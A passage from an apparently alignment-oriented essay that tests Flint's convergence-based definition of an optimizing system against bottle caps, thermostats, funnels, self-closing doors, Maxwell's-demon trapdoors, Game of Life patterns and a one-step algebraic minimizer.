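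A later version of the law covers clamps and caps by adding a term *K* for buffering. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *E* is the essential variable, *D* the disturbance and *R* the regulator's response. Principia Cybernetica's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* defines buffering as the passive absorption or damping of perturbations, and gives the example of the walls of a room with a thermostat. Suppose the room faces 16 kinds of weather, or 4 bits. If the walls remove 1 bit and a heater with four settings removes 2, at least 1 bit is left, so the room will have at least two different temperatures.

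The other two methods on Principia Cybernetica's list are feedback, which corrects an error after it appears, and feedforward, which acts on a disturbance before it causes an error. The chess guard has to use feedforward to protect the set, because it no longer has any preference about the set once a piece has moved.

We could therefore say that only the part of regulation that comes from *V*(*R*) is optimizing. The guard and the fencer would count, because they rely on varied responses. The cap, the shell and the clamp wouldn't, because all their regulation comes from *K*. Welding a cap on doesn't make it more like the superintelligent cap, because welding increases *K* but leaves *V*(*R*) at zero.

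This seems to be the most useful thing that cybernetics adds to the argument, but it works only if we can tell a response from a buffer. Some containers have a rubber ring that presses harder against the neck as the pressure inside rises, taking a slightly different shape at every pressure. We could call these shapes responses, in which case the ring has a lot of variety, or we could call the whole effect buffering. We can't tell from the inequality which is right.

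### Where the energy comes from

An older classification would settle the case of the rubber ring. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) separated active from passive behavior before asking whether any of it had a purpose. Behavior is active if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if all that energy comes from the immediate input, as when somebody throws a stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it.

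The rubber ring is passive because the pressure in the container supplies the energy that moves it. The cap is passive too, since it pushes back only when something pushes it. Rosenblueth and colleagues divide only active behavior into purposeful and purposeless, so they would classify the cap as neither. Ashby starts from the variable being protected and therefore groups the shell with the fencer.

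Active behavior isn't necessarily purposeful either. Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed toward any particular final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but they can also shoot at random, so reaching a goal isn't intrinsic to how a gun works. Rosenblueth and colleagues do call a torpedo that seeks its target intrinsically purposeful. Much later, Hubinger and colleagues drew a similar distinction between what a system is for and what the system itself optimizes for.

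The chess guard is harder to classify than the torpedo. Its robot is active because it runs on its own battery. But Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Like a clock's movement, keeping a chess set where it is doesn't seem to have a final condition.

They also say that all purposeful behavior may be considered to need negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the behavior. In the strictest case, the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the object does. While the guard is succeeding, all the pieces are in position and that difference is zero, so the robot has to respond to the cat instead. Catching the cat does have a final condition, and the cat's distance from the robot's gripper is an error that the robot can reduce. A good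 guard would also predict where the cat is going, just as a cat runs toward the place where a mouse will be. The guard's behavior therefore fits their idea of purpose easily if we look at how it responds to threats.

The energy criterion is less convincing. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a soaring bird as passive because the wind supplies the energy. By this criterion, a bird soaring back to its nest isn't behaving purposefully, although it would be if it flapped its wings. The same goes for a glider pilot steering toward an airfield. Purposefulness in these cases surely depends on what controls the direction of travel, and a small amount of energy can control a much larger amount. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that each division in their scheme arbitrarily picks out one feature they found interesting, and that many other classifications were possible.

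### Constraint as the basic idea

The unfinished working note *Robust Constraint* proposes defining optimization in terms of constraint, if we want to keep the notion of optimization at all. The reasoning is that all optimization has to be robust. Someone who improves a piece of rock presumably doesn't want it to dissolve 100 milliseconds later. Even if they care only about those 100 milliseconds, their plan has to survive whatever might interrupt it before they finish.

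This is a good argument that optimizing involves constraining something. It gives no reason to think that everything that constrains is an optimizer, and that conclusion doesn't appear in the note.

The simplest version of the definition needs four ingredients:

- *C* is a set of constraints on the system.
- *f*(*C*) is the set of states that are compatible with those constraints.
- *τ* takes each state to the set of states that could come next.
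- *Φ* gives a state 1 if it is in the target set and 0 if it isn't.

The constraints *t-robustly* constrain the system if every state that could result after *t* steps is in the target set:

*Φ*(*τ*ᵗ(*f*(*C*))) = {1}.

A more general version replaces 0 and 1 with degrees of success and requires every possible result to reach some level *p*.

For the bottle, let *C* require that the water is inside and the cap is on, and let each step be one day. If no possible course of events gets the water out within 30 days, the bottle meets the condition at *t* = 30. The condition doesn't depend on whether water would return from outside, so pure retention can meet it.

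However, "every state that could result" is a very demanding condition. The cap in our earlier example had a 0.1% chance of losing the water on any given day, so that bottle fails even at *t* = 1. *Robust Constraint* suggests extending the definition with probabilities, which would let us say that the cap succeeds with a probability of 0.97 over 30 days.

Another problem is that the formula checks only the states at step *t*, although the note describes the condition as keeping the system in the target region for at least that long. A bottle that somebody always empties on day 10 and refills on day 20 can still pass at *t* = 30. Requiring the condition to hold at every step up to *t* would easily fix this.

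*Robust Constraint* calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" and rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless there are good theoretical reasons to include it. But a marble that starts anywhere in a bowl meets the original formula, provided that *t* is long enough for it to settle at the bottom. The formula therefore applies to both the marble and a sufficiently reliable cap, and anyone who wants a definition of optimization that excludes them has to add something to the formula.

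The note speculates that discussions of optimization in AI risk are really about two levels of constraint, with the second acting on the first, but it breaks off before developing the idea. One possible continuation is that an optimizer maintains the constraints that protect its target. The chess guard could repair a broken window latch, and the superintelligent cap could replace a worn thread, while an ordinary cap with a worn thread gets looser.

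Two levels aren't enough, though. Manufacturers sometimes shrink a plastic sleeve over a bottle cap to stop it from coming loose. The sleeve constrains the cap and the cap constrains the water, but the sleeve is as passive as the cap. The guard differs from both because it notices when a constraint is failing and responds.

*Robust Constraint* also argues that talking about constraint weakens the familiar objection that we can describe anything as optimized to do whatever it does. This is true, because constraint doesn't imply a purpose. Nobody disputes that a cap constrains water, but this claim is easier to accept because it is weaker, and it leaves open whether the cap is an optimizer.

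### Adding the threats to the description

A defender of Flint's definition could reply that we described the chess guard badly. The definition applies to whole systems, so we should include the robot and the cat, not only the chess set that the robot protects.

Let the target set contain the states in which the pieces are in position and the cat is off the table. The basin also contains states in which the pieces are in position but the cat is on the table, as long as the robot can reach the cat in time. If we put the cat back, the robot removes it again. The basin is now larger than the target set, so the guard passes Flint's test.

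The cap seems different because it only withstands threats. A tight cap does nothing to make a child stop tugging at it. Similarly, a glass case over the chess set protects the pieces from the cat but doesn't make the cat leave.

But threats often go away on their own. Suppose a cat on the table has a 50% chance of leaving within an hour, and a 60% chance of knocking over a piece before it leaves. A glass case prevents the damage without affecting how long the cat stays. A robot gets the cat off the table within an hour 95% of the time, but the cat has a 5% chance of knocking over a piece first.

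| Protection | Cat gone within an hour | All pieces in position when the cat has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 40% |
| Glass case | 50% | 100% |
| Robot | 95% | 95% |

The glass case is better than the robot at reaching the new target set, in which the cat is gone and every piece is in position. So if we simply add threats to the description, the case passes too. The capped bottle can pass in the same way. If we shake it, the water sloshes and then settles, so the system moves from the set of states with water inside to the smaller set with *still* water inside.

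The middle column shows that only the robot makes the cat leave sooner. But we know this from comparing the case with the robot to the case with no protection, and Flint's definition was supposed to work without such a baseline.

Some guards can't remove a threat, but they restore the defense against it when something disturbs that defense. Somebody holding an umbrella over a chess set can't stop the rain, but if a gust pushes the umbrella aside, they bring it back, and if the wind changes, they tilt it the other way. An ordinary screw cap doesn't recover like this, because if we loosen it by half a turn, it stays loose.

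These cases suggest a better repair: count keeping something in place as optimizing when it depends on another part of the system recovering from disturbances. The chess pieces stay in position because the robot keeps removing the cat, or because the umbrella keeps returning to the right place. A glass case would protect the pieces even if the cat never left. Likewise, a cap would keep water in a bottle even if the water never stopped sloshing.

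This repair changes Flint's definition but keeps the idea behind it. If we only enlarge the description, we have to say that the guard's system is optimizing for a state with no cat on the table. That isn't the AI's goal, since it would let cats stay if they stopped knocking things over. With the repair, we can say that the system optimizes for keeping the chess set in position, and does so by removing cats.

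However, a bottle cap also relies on recovery. The plastic bends slightly when we press on it and springs back when we let go. If it stayed bent after every knock, it would eventually stop sealing the bottle. We find this small amount of recovery only if we track the shape of the plastic instead of describing the cap as a single rigid piece.

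## Whether the verdict depends on how the system is described

Whether a bottle cap passes Flint's test may depend on how we describe it, if it recovers its shape when we track how the plastic deforms but recovers nothing when we call it rigid. A reader of Flint's essay raised this objection about the water. She thought Flint had arbitrarily set the basin of attraction equal to the target set, and saw no reason why the basin couldn't include every arrangement of the water, inside or outside the bottle.

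### A cap that lets water in

She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The molecules bounce around the room until each one hits the cap and passes through, so all the water ends up in the bottle. She argued that if we set the basin equal to the target set, this bottle fails Flint's test just as an ordinary capped bottle does, before anyone has looked at what the cap does.

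In Flint's definition, once we have chosen the configuration space and the target set, the way the system moves determines the basin. Flint's presentation could suggest that an analyst chooses the basin too, because it lists the basin next to the target set. With the one-way cap, arrangements with water all over the room lead to the target, so they belong to the basin and the bottle meets the definition.

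Her proposed repair avoids the confusion. The analyst first fixes a set of candidate starting states that is larger than the target set, and then the system's behavior settles whether it is optimizing. We can try this with the equation for the refilling machine, applied to a single molecule of water vapor. Let *l* be the daily chance that a molecule in the bottle gets out, and *r* the daily chance that one in the room gets in. With some made-up values, the chances of finding the molecule in the bottle after a year are:

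| Cap | *l* | *r* | Starting inside | Starting outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with a perfect seal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-way | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.97 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The ordinary cap still fails, whichever larger set we pick, because no state outside the target set leads into it.

Other systems are more sensitive to the choice. If the candidates include states in which the bottle is smashed, the one-way cap fails from those states too, and we have to decide how many failures to tolerate.

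### Whether a one-way cap could work without power

The one-way cap resembles Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in the nineteenth century. The demon watches the molecules of a gas and opens a tiny door between two chambers only for certain ones. In 1912 the physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered replacing the demon with a trapdoor that opens in only one direction. Molecules on one side push it open and go through, while molecules on the other side push it shut, so it looks as if one chamber must fill up as the other empties.

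If that happened, the difference in pressure could drive an engine that ran only on heat from its surroundings. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out. Smoluchowski saw that the trapdoor fails because it has a temperature too. A door light enough for a single molecule to push open is also light enough to jitter open by itself, and while it is open, molecules escape. When the door and the gas are at the same temperature, the two flows cancel.

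Skordos and Zurek (1991) tested this with a computer simulation in *Maxwell's Demon, Rectifiers, and the Second Law*. They simulated two flat chambers of equal area, containing 20 to 500 molecules that collided like billiard balls. A door covered the opening between the chambers. It slid between two stops, one at the dividing wall and the other inside the left chamber, so it could open to the left but not to the right.

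They first kept the densities in the two chambers unequal by constantly moving molecules from the far wall of one chamber into the other. Under these conditions the door worked well as a one-way valve. With 500 molecules, the flow was 22 times as large when the right chamber was crowded as when the left one was, and with 100 molecules it was 17 times as large.

When Skordos and Zurek left the gas alone, this advantage disappeared. In a run with 20 molecules, the left chamber held 48.6% of them on average. It held less than half because the door takes up space in that chamber. If the molecules spread evenly over the remaining area, 48.4% of them would be on the left. Skordos and Zurek also opened a second hole in the wall, with no door. If the trapdoor had been pumping molecules to the left, they would have flowed back through this hole, but there was no such flow.

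They then cooled the door by repeatedly halving its speed whenever it was near its closed position and transferring the lost energy to the molecules. In this run the door also had a tenth of the mass of a molecule. The door's average temperature was 11 kelvin, compared with 270 kelvin for the particles overall, and the left chamber now held about 76% of the gas, even though molecules were flowing back through an open hole.

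The program could move heat from a cold door to a warm gas without using any work. A real refrigerator working between those temperatures would need at least 23.5 joules of work for every joule it took from the door.

For water vapor in a room, the result means that a passive cap at room temperature must change *l* and *r* by the same factor. The chance of finding a molecule in the bottle settles at *r*/(*r* + *l*), which has to equal the bottle's share of the room, or 1/100,000 in our example. If a cap reduces *l* to 0.1% a day, then *r* is about one in 100 million. So the cap can make the vapor's escape very slow, but it can't change where the vapor ends up. (Liquid water is more complicated because its molecules attract each other, and in humid enough air it doesn't evaporate at all.)

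The Johns Hopkins reader's example still works despite this, since a definition should also give the right answer for imaginary caps, and a powered one-way cap is possible anyway. Gathering water also doesn't always take a battery. A bottle containing dry calcium chloride will collect water from the air, because the salt binds the water and releases heat into the room. The bottle stops collecting water when the salt can take up no more, so it uses up an imbalance that was there at the start.

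### Why gathering water releases heat

The salt, the cooled door and a marble settling in a bowl all release energy as heat. They have to, because the laws governing how molecules move are reversible. If we knew the exact state of every particle in a sealed room, we could work out the room's state a minute earlier. Two different states therefore can't turn into the same one, because we couldn't then tell which of them had come before.

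Suppose a toy room has eight possible states, two of which have the water in the bottle. A reversible rule can achieve retention, meaning it keeps the room within those two states, for example by switching back and forth between them. But no reversible rule can send all eight states into those two, because it must send different states to different states.

Now suppose that the air can also have four temperatures, and that it always starts at the lowest. The eight starting states can end up as eight different states, with two arrangements of the water at each of four temperatures, so the rule is reversible after all. Someone tracking only the water sees eight states shrink to two, because the differences between them are now partly in the air's temperature.

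Mandal's *Modeling Maxwell's demon* explains Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kθ* ln 2 of heat, where *θ* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Moving half a litre of water from random positions in the room into the bottle narrows down its position by about 2.8 × 10²⁶ bits, as we found with Yudkowsky's measure. At room temperature, this releases at least 800,000 joules of heat, about as much as a 3-kilowatt kettle produces in four and a half minutes. Keeping the water in has no such minimum, because a molecule that hits the underside of the cap can bounce off with all its energy.

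One reader argued that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition, because entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a description, tends to increase. Fungal spores in a sealed box of dirt will grow into a mushroom, but there are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms into a grown mushroom than into dirt with the nutrients still in it. The target set is therefore larger than the set of starting states, while Flint's definition requires it to be smaller. The reader thought a different configuration space might match our intuitions better, but saw no rigorous way to choose one.

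Another reader applied the same reasoning to the universe. If we count each large-scale description once, the universe moves from a huge variety of states to one, an extremely thin gas at a uniform temperature, and so counts as an extremely powerful optimizer. If we count microscopic states instead, the reader thought, the target set is identical to the basin.

A marble in a bowl passes Flint's test only if we leave out the heat when we measure the basin of attraction and the target set. An ordinary capped bottle fails whether or not we count the heat, because spilled water stays outside.

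### Variables that reset themselves

We can also make a system look like an optimizer by adding variables. One of Flint's readers pointed out that we can give any system any number of dummy variables that return to zero at every step. The basin grows with each new variable while the target set stays the same size.

For example, suppose we add 100 switches to the capped bottle, and they all turn off every second. The target set is now the arrangements with the water inside and every switch off. If the water starts inside, the system reaches this set within a second from any of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the switches. The basin is 2¹⁰⁰ times as large as the target set, so the capped bottle meets Flint's conditions and scores 100 bits.

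If the switches are imaginary, Flint can reject the description, because the essay's method requires analyzing complete physical systems. If they are real, something has to turn them off, and doing so must release heat. The system is then a capped bottle next to a machine that resets switches, and the machine accounts for all 100 bits.

But real objects often have variables that reset themselves without any extra machinery. A reader gave the example of a bottle cap's springy shape. Let the configuration space be all the shapes the plastic can take and the target set be its resting shape. The basin then includes every shape from which the plastic recovers, and its rim is where the plastic creases or cracks. The cap is an optimizing system for its own shape. (It needs to lose heat as well. A perfectly elastic cap would wobble forever.)

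The reader worried that if an AI program incidentally kept some simple quantity within a range, such as the average size of a neural network's weights, we couldn't tell from the definition whether this was cause for concern or as trivial as a bottle cap keeping its shape.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) encounters a similar problem in a much simpler world. Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Four live cells in a square, known as a block, stay the same forever. The post compares a block to a bottle cap and says the block isn't an optimizing system.

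A single live cell placed far from the block has no live neighbors, so it dies at the next step, and the board again contains only the block. The post originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system because stray cells die there. A later correction acknowledges that by this criterion any finite pattern is an optimizing system, which isn't very interesting.

A block can also repair itself. If we delete one of its cells, the empty corner has exactly three live neighbors, so the cell comes back to life. A live cell placed right next to the block can destroy it, but that only limits the size of the basin. By Flint's conditions, a block seems to be an optimizing system for its own shape, just as a springy cap is.

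A reader of the Game of Life post suggested dividing the world into independent parts. For example, if two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide, nothing people here are doing will affect the collision, so we can analyze the planets and the people separately. This works well for the stray cell and the switches, because neither affects the block or the water. It doesn't work as well for the springy plastic, since a cap that stayed bent might leak.

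Evaporation can produce convergence too. Chantiel imagined water in a bottle cap. The water tends to evaporate, so the cap ends up dry from a wide range of starting states. We can't always dismiss this as a move toward greater disorder, because in a sealed container the vapor might condense into a small puddle with the same entropy as before. The surroundings would gain entropy, but Chantiel pointed out that people and robots also increase the entropy of their surroundings.

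Flint agreed that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense the vapor in the middle would be an optimizing system. It would be like a ball rolling down a hill, with nothing resembling agency. But Flint's example was a cap screwed onto a bottle, which doesn't gather water.

A cap can even prevent convergence. If we leave a cold, open bottle in a humid room, water from the air condenses inside it while the glass stays cold enough. Screwing on the cap stops this.

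### Where the system ends, and when

The Johns Hopkins reader noticed that the same behavior can pass or fail depending on what we include in the system. Flint says that billiard balls rolling on a table aren't an optimizing system, because if we move one of them, they come to rest in different places. She imagined a table with no friction and no energy lost in collisions, where the balls would keep rolling until each fell into a pocket, though a robot might have to nudge any that got stuck in a repeating pattern. The real table fails if we count friction as part of the system, because the balls stop wherever they happen to be. But if we treat friction as an outside perturbation, she argued, the system tends toward having every ball in a pocket, even if friction always stops it from getting there.

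Her other example was a satellite. If the target is its present orbit, the rockets that correct its course are part of the optimizing system and atmospheric drag is a perturbation. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the roles are reversed.

We can also redraw the boundary around a bottle. We could treat someone who refills it at the tap whenever it is empty as part of the system or as an outside influence. If we include this person, the system converges on having water in the bottle. But the cap doesn't bring the water back, because the person would also refill a bottle without one.

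*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that we have to choose one before we can say whether the system is the source of its own actions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

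This objection seems too strong. A passenger on a train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to the seat. Both speeds are objective facts, even though speed depends on a frame of reference. The alternative in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* also needs a boundary. It requires an agent to have a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the system's internal states, and we can't tell which states are internal until we decide where the system ends.

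The verdict also depends on the time limit. A marble released at the top of a bowl won't have settled half a second later, so it fails if the limit is short enough. A satellite without rockets in low orbit seems to stay there if we watch it for a day, but over a long enough period it falls to Earth.

We also have to decide whether reaching the target is enough. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* separates *achieving* a property, which means having it at some step, from *fixing* it, which means having it at every step from some point on. A molecule of vapor in a room with an open bottle will almost certainly enter the bottle eventually, but it will leave again, so it achieves the target without fixing it. If achieving were enough, then given unlimited time an open bottle would count as an optimizing system for a single molecule.

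Changing the time limit doesn't help an ordinary cap pass. Spilled water has no time to come back if the limit is short, and the cap eventually leaks if the limit is very long.

### What to hold fixed

Insisting on a single configuration space can limit these redescriptions. Flint wants it to consist of the physical states of the whole system, even for a computer program, which rules out imaginary switches. But the physical states of a capped bottle include every shape of the plastic, so the cap's elasticity still counts. They also include the heat, and if we count every microscopic state, no isolated system converges on a smaller set.

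The reader who thought of the dummy variables suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space. Adding 100 switches makes the description longer and doesn't help us predict where the water goes, so we should leave them out. The reader admitted that the result would still depend on what the observer considers simple, but hoped that different observers' scores might at least agree within a constant factor. A similar theorem exists for the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. The reader suspected that a similar result might not be possible for optimization.

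Simplicity doesn't solve the problem for another of the reader's examples, a program that only sets a variable to 0 over and over. The program scores 8 bits if the variable takes up 8 bits of memory and 64 if it takes up 64, although the second version is no more impressive. The extra memory is real, so a description that left it out would be wrong. The Game of Life post also considered measuring the size of a set by the number of patterns, how large they are or the complexity of the whole set, but found no clearly correct choice.

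A better reply is to say what a system optimizes *for*, since it may optimize for one thing and not another. A cap, for example, optimizes for its own shape but not for water in the bottle. Filan wanted a simple yes-or-no answer to whether a computer program is an optimizer, and this reply gives that up. If nearly every program optimizes for something, a programmer needs to know which targets to worry about.

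We need to name both the target and the variable that has to recover. If we named only the target, somebody could choose "water inside and all switches off", and the capped bottle would converge on that whenever the water started inside. If we are asking about the water, we should move it out of the bottle and see whether it returns. Turning on some switches or squeezing the cap doesn't test this.

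With both of these fixed, an ordinary cap fails under every description we have considered. Spilled water stays outside whether we track every molecule or only the water level, and whether or not we include the switches, the plastic and the heat. To change the result, we would have to change the equipment, for example by cooling a trapdoor, putting salt in the bottle or giving somebody the job of refilling it. Flint's broader statement that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system holds for the water but is false for the shape of the cap.

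## Which designed tools the convergence test includes and excludes

People design bottle caps to keep water in bottles, and the cap fails Flint's test for exactly that job. Some other tools pass the test for the jobs that people made them to do. We can find out which ones pass by putting a range of tools through the same steps:

1. Choose the variable that the tool is supposed to affect, such as the depth of a nail.
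2. Let the target set be the states that people want from the tool, such as the nail being flush with the wood.
3. Leave the tool alone, with nobody using it, and see which starting states lead to the target set. These states are the basin of attraction.
4. Push the variable out of the target set and see whether it returns.

| Tool | Variable | Target | Basin | Push and result | Flint's test | Ordinary judgement |
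| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer on a bench | Depth of a nail | Flush | Already flush | Pull the nail up: it stays up | Fails | Not an optimizer |
| Crate of apples | Positions of the apples | All in the crate | All in the crate already | Put an apple on the floor: it stays there | Fails | Not an optimizer |
| Funnel in a jar | Position of a drop of water | In the jar | In the jar or the funnel | Put the drop back near the rim: it runs down | Passes | Not an optimizer |
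| Self-closing door | Angle of the door | Shut | Every angle | Push it open: it swings shut | Passes | Not an optimizer |
| Float valve in a cistern | Water level | At the mark | Every level up to the mark | Scoop some water out: the cistern refills | Passes | Unclear |
| Thermostat and heater in winter | Room temperature | Close to the setting | Any ordinary temperature | Open a window for a while: the room warms up again | Passes | A simple one, perhaps |
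| Pocket calculator after working out 6 × 7 | Number on the display | 42 | 42 already | Change the display to 41: it stays at 41 | Fails | Not an optimizer |

A float valve refills a toilet. Its hollow float rises with the water and shuts off the supply at a set level. The last column is only a guess at what most people would say.

One reader of Flint's essay argued that the test's verdicts depend heavily on whether the target set feels like a natural category to the observer, and that people learn such categories partly from systems built around them. For example, "shut" seems an obvious state to pick out because we have all used doors, but to someone who had never seen a door, it would be just one angle among many.

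### Why having a designer doesn't settle the verdict

All seven tools have designers, but four pass the test and three fail. Tools with the same purpose can also get different results. Someone who wants the kitchen door shut could have an ordinary door or one with a spring, but only the one with the spring passes, because an ordinary door stays wherever people leave it.

A door can also pass the test by accident. If its hinges are crooked, it may swing shut under its own weight. Like the door with the spring, it passes because it returns to the same place from every angle.

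*The ground of optimization* claims that people discover optimizing systems and don't design them. In its view, the world already contains countless basins, and people find ways to start things in the useful ones and then leave them alone. The Johns Hopkins reader objected that somebody designed Flint's own program for the square root of 2. She is right about the program, but I think a weaker claim survives, which is that a designer can choose which system to build but not whether it converges once it exists.

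Sophisticated design doesn't guarantee that a tool passes the test either. Flint says that a neural network that identifies faces in photographs by running each image through its layers once is an AI system but not an optimizing system. Adding a spring that costs a few dollars is enough to make a door pass.

This independence from design is an advantage when the test is applied to the bottle cap, because the cap gets no credit for its designer's work. But the test also doesn't depend on anything else about where the convergence comes from, so it includes the funnel.

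### Funnels, doors and degrees of robustness

A funnel has no sensor and always does the same thing. Water runs down it because of its shape, just as water stays in a bottle because of the shape of the cap. If we rejected the cap for being inanimate, we should reject the funnel too.

Flint accepts cases like the funnel, including a container built to gather water in its center. The defense is that optimization comes in degrees and the funnel does very little of it. This would be a good argument if the funnel scored lower than the thermostat on some reasonable measure.

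A funnel can score higher than a thermostat on the measure that compares the size of the basin with the size of the target. A funnel 10 centimetres across at the top and 1 centimetre across at the spout brings water from anywhere in the wide opening to an area one hundredth of the size, which scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A door that can open to 90 degrees and ends up within 1 degree of shut scores about 6.5 bits. A thermostat that can start anywhere in a range of 30 degrees and brings the room to within a band of 1 degree scores about 4.9 bits. Tracking other variables could change these figures, but there is no obvious reason why a fair choice of variables would put the thermostat first.

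Robustness looks more promising, because a thermostat copes with changes in the weather. A heater passes Flint's test even without a thermostat. Suppose a room loses 50 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If a 1-kilowatt heater is always on, the room settles at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, whatever temperature it starts at. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 20°C and returns to 20°C after somebody briefly opens a window.

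If the outdoor temperature falls to −10°C, this room settles at 10°C instead. With a thermostat set to 20°C and a 2-kilowatt heater, the room stays at about 20°C at both outdoor temperatures, because the heater runs half the time when it is 0°C outside and three quarters of the time when it is −10°C. The thermostat fails to keep the room at 20°C only when the outdoor temperature drops below −20°C, because the heater is then too weak even when it runs constantly.

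Both rooms recover when something changes their temperature, but only the room with the thermostat still settles at the same temperature when the conditions that determine where it settles change. The self-closing door is like the room without a thermostat. It shuts again after a gust, but a steady wind might hold it ajar because the spring doesn't adjust its force to the strength of the wind.

However, we could fit a spring so stiff that no ordinary wind holds the door open. The funnel already works under many conditions, since it sends water, oil or syrup to the same jar. An object can be as robust through sheer strength as through responding well to disturbances. The cap welded to its bottle raised the same problem.

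A thermostat is also more fragile than a funnel in some ways, since cutting one thin wire disables it. Flint similarly observes that adding a robot to a ball in a valley makes the system more fragile in some ways. So robustness doesn't clearly put the thermostat above the funnel unless we decide in advance that changes in the weather matter more than cut wires.

### Giving a tool a new target

A better way to separate these tools is by whether a tiny change can give them a new target, which also distinguished the robot from the marble. Flint calls this property *retargetability* and suggests that it may point to something like the concept of an agent. If a system is retargetable, people can look for a small change that makes its target match their own goal.

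A digital thermostat is easy to retarget. Suppose it stores its setting as a binary number, so that 20 is 10100. Flipping one digit gives 10110, which is 22, and the room now converges on 22°C as reliably as it did on 20°C. A float valve is nearly as easy to retarget, because bending its arm by a few millimetres makes the cistern fill to a new level. We have to move a funnel to change where its water ends up, and we have to rebuild part of a self-closing door to change the angle at which it comes to rest.

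So far, this matches ordinary judgement well. Changes this small can retarget the thermostat and the float valve, but not the funnel or the door. But we can easily make a funnel retargetable. If we fit a small flap under the spout, a light push on the flap sends the water into the left jar or the right one. If we fit a flexible hose instead, we can have as many targets as we like. Neither change seems to bring the funnel any closer to being an optimizer.

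One of Flint's readers observed that we can retarget an agent more easily by changing what comes before its decision, such as its sensors, than by changing what comes after, such as its actuators. The reader's example was a thermostat. Turning up the dial makes the room warmer, and so does tampering with the sensor so that it reads too low. If it reads 2 degrees low, the room ends up 2 degrees warmer than the setting.

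If we instead swap the 2-kilowatt heater for a 1.5-kilowatt one, the heater runs for longer, but the room still reaches 20°C as long as the weather isn't too cold. Similarly, partly closing the supply pipe to a cistern makes it fill more slowly, but the float valve still stops the water at the same mark.

In the funnel with a hose, by contrast, moving the end of the hose, the last part the water passes through, changes where the water goes. The funnel has no sensor. This suggests a stricter condition, that changing what the system detects should change its target, but moderate changes to how it acts should not. The thermostat and the float valve meet this condition, and the two funnels don't.

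I think this is the best way to separate them, but we can apply the condition only if we can tell which part of the system detects and which part acts. Flint calls a system *dualistic* to the extent that we can separate what does the optimizing from what gets optimized, and the essay's definition deliberately doesn't require this. A robot moving a vase is dualistic, but a tree isn't. A tree cut down at the base can sprout a new trunk, but no single part of it controls the regrowth.

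We also can't identify the part that does the optimizing just by seeing what is fragile. One reader at first liked the idea that a system contains an optimizer if it withstands changes to the thing being optimized but not to the thing doing the optimizing. The reader then thought of a counterexample, an AI that isn't fragile because it keeps optimizing when one of its servers fails. Flint agreed that duality isn't a good measure of whether a system contains something like an AI.

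### A solver that finishes in one step

The convergence test also seems to exclude some tools whose whole job is optimization. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked about a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. It works out a formula for the function's slope and solves for the point where the slope is zero. (This works for convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no other low points to confuse it.)

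Suppose we want the lowest point of *x*² − 6*x* + 11. The slope is 2*x* − 6, which is zero when *x* is 6/2, so the program returns 3 without making or improving a guess.

A program that uses gradient descent, the method in Flint's square-root example, reaches the same answer gradually. If it starts at 0 and subtracts a tenth of the slope each time, its next estimates are 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, and they continue toward 3. If somebody changes the estimate to 10 along the way, the next one is 8.6, and later estimates fall back toward 3.

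If somebody changes the algebraic program's stored 6 to an 8 just before the division, the program returns 4, because nothing later in the calculation corrects the mistake. The program therefore lacks the property that Flint found so unusual in the square-root program.

Yet the program is an optimization algorithm in the ordinary computer-science sense, which Flint's essay starts from. That sense doesn't depend on how the program finds the solution. A definition that counts a ball in a valley but not this program is very different from the ordinary one.

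Wentworth objected more broadly that Flint's definition depends on time. An optimization problem is to find the highest or lowest value of a function, and it can be stated without mentioning time. A program could also test many options at once and pick the best, without its answer improving as it runs.

One could argue that many one-step methods contain a loop. For example, the quadratic formula includes a square root, which a computer may find by repeated correction. Wentworth answered that such a loop solves only a subproblem. It converges on the square root of some number, which is not what the user wanted to optimize.

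Another commenter preferred to reserve "optimizer" for things that improve a state step by step and to use "maximizer" for things that find the highest value by any method. This would remove the contradiction, but anyone who worries about powerful optimizers would presumably have to worry about powerful maximizers too.

One could also reply that the algebraic program passes the test. Before it runs, the memory reserved for its answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains 3. So we could take the basin to be all possible contents of that memory and the target to be the much smaller set containing only the correct answer.

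Wentworth pointed out that this argument works for every deterministic program with an output, and asked whether every program is an optimizer. The commenter who had offered the argument answered "Pretty much, yes", but said that such a program is not a very interesting optimizer. The commenter also saw no way for the definition to rank gradient descent above the algebraic program, and thought that, if anything, the algebraic program optimizes more because it reaches the answer sooner. Wentworth still thought that the algebraic program was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and expected a definition to explain why.

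The disagreement came up again in the comments on *Selection vs Control*. Someone asked why the starting point couldn't be the initial state of the computer. Wentworth replied that the initial states might not overlap with the target states, but Flint's definition needs the target to be part of the larger set.

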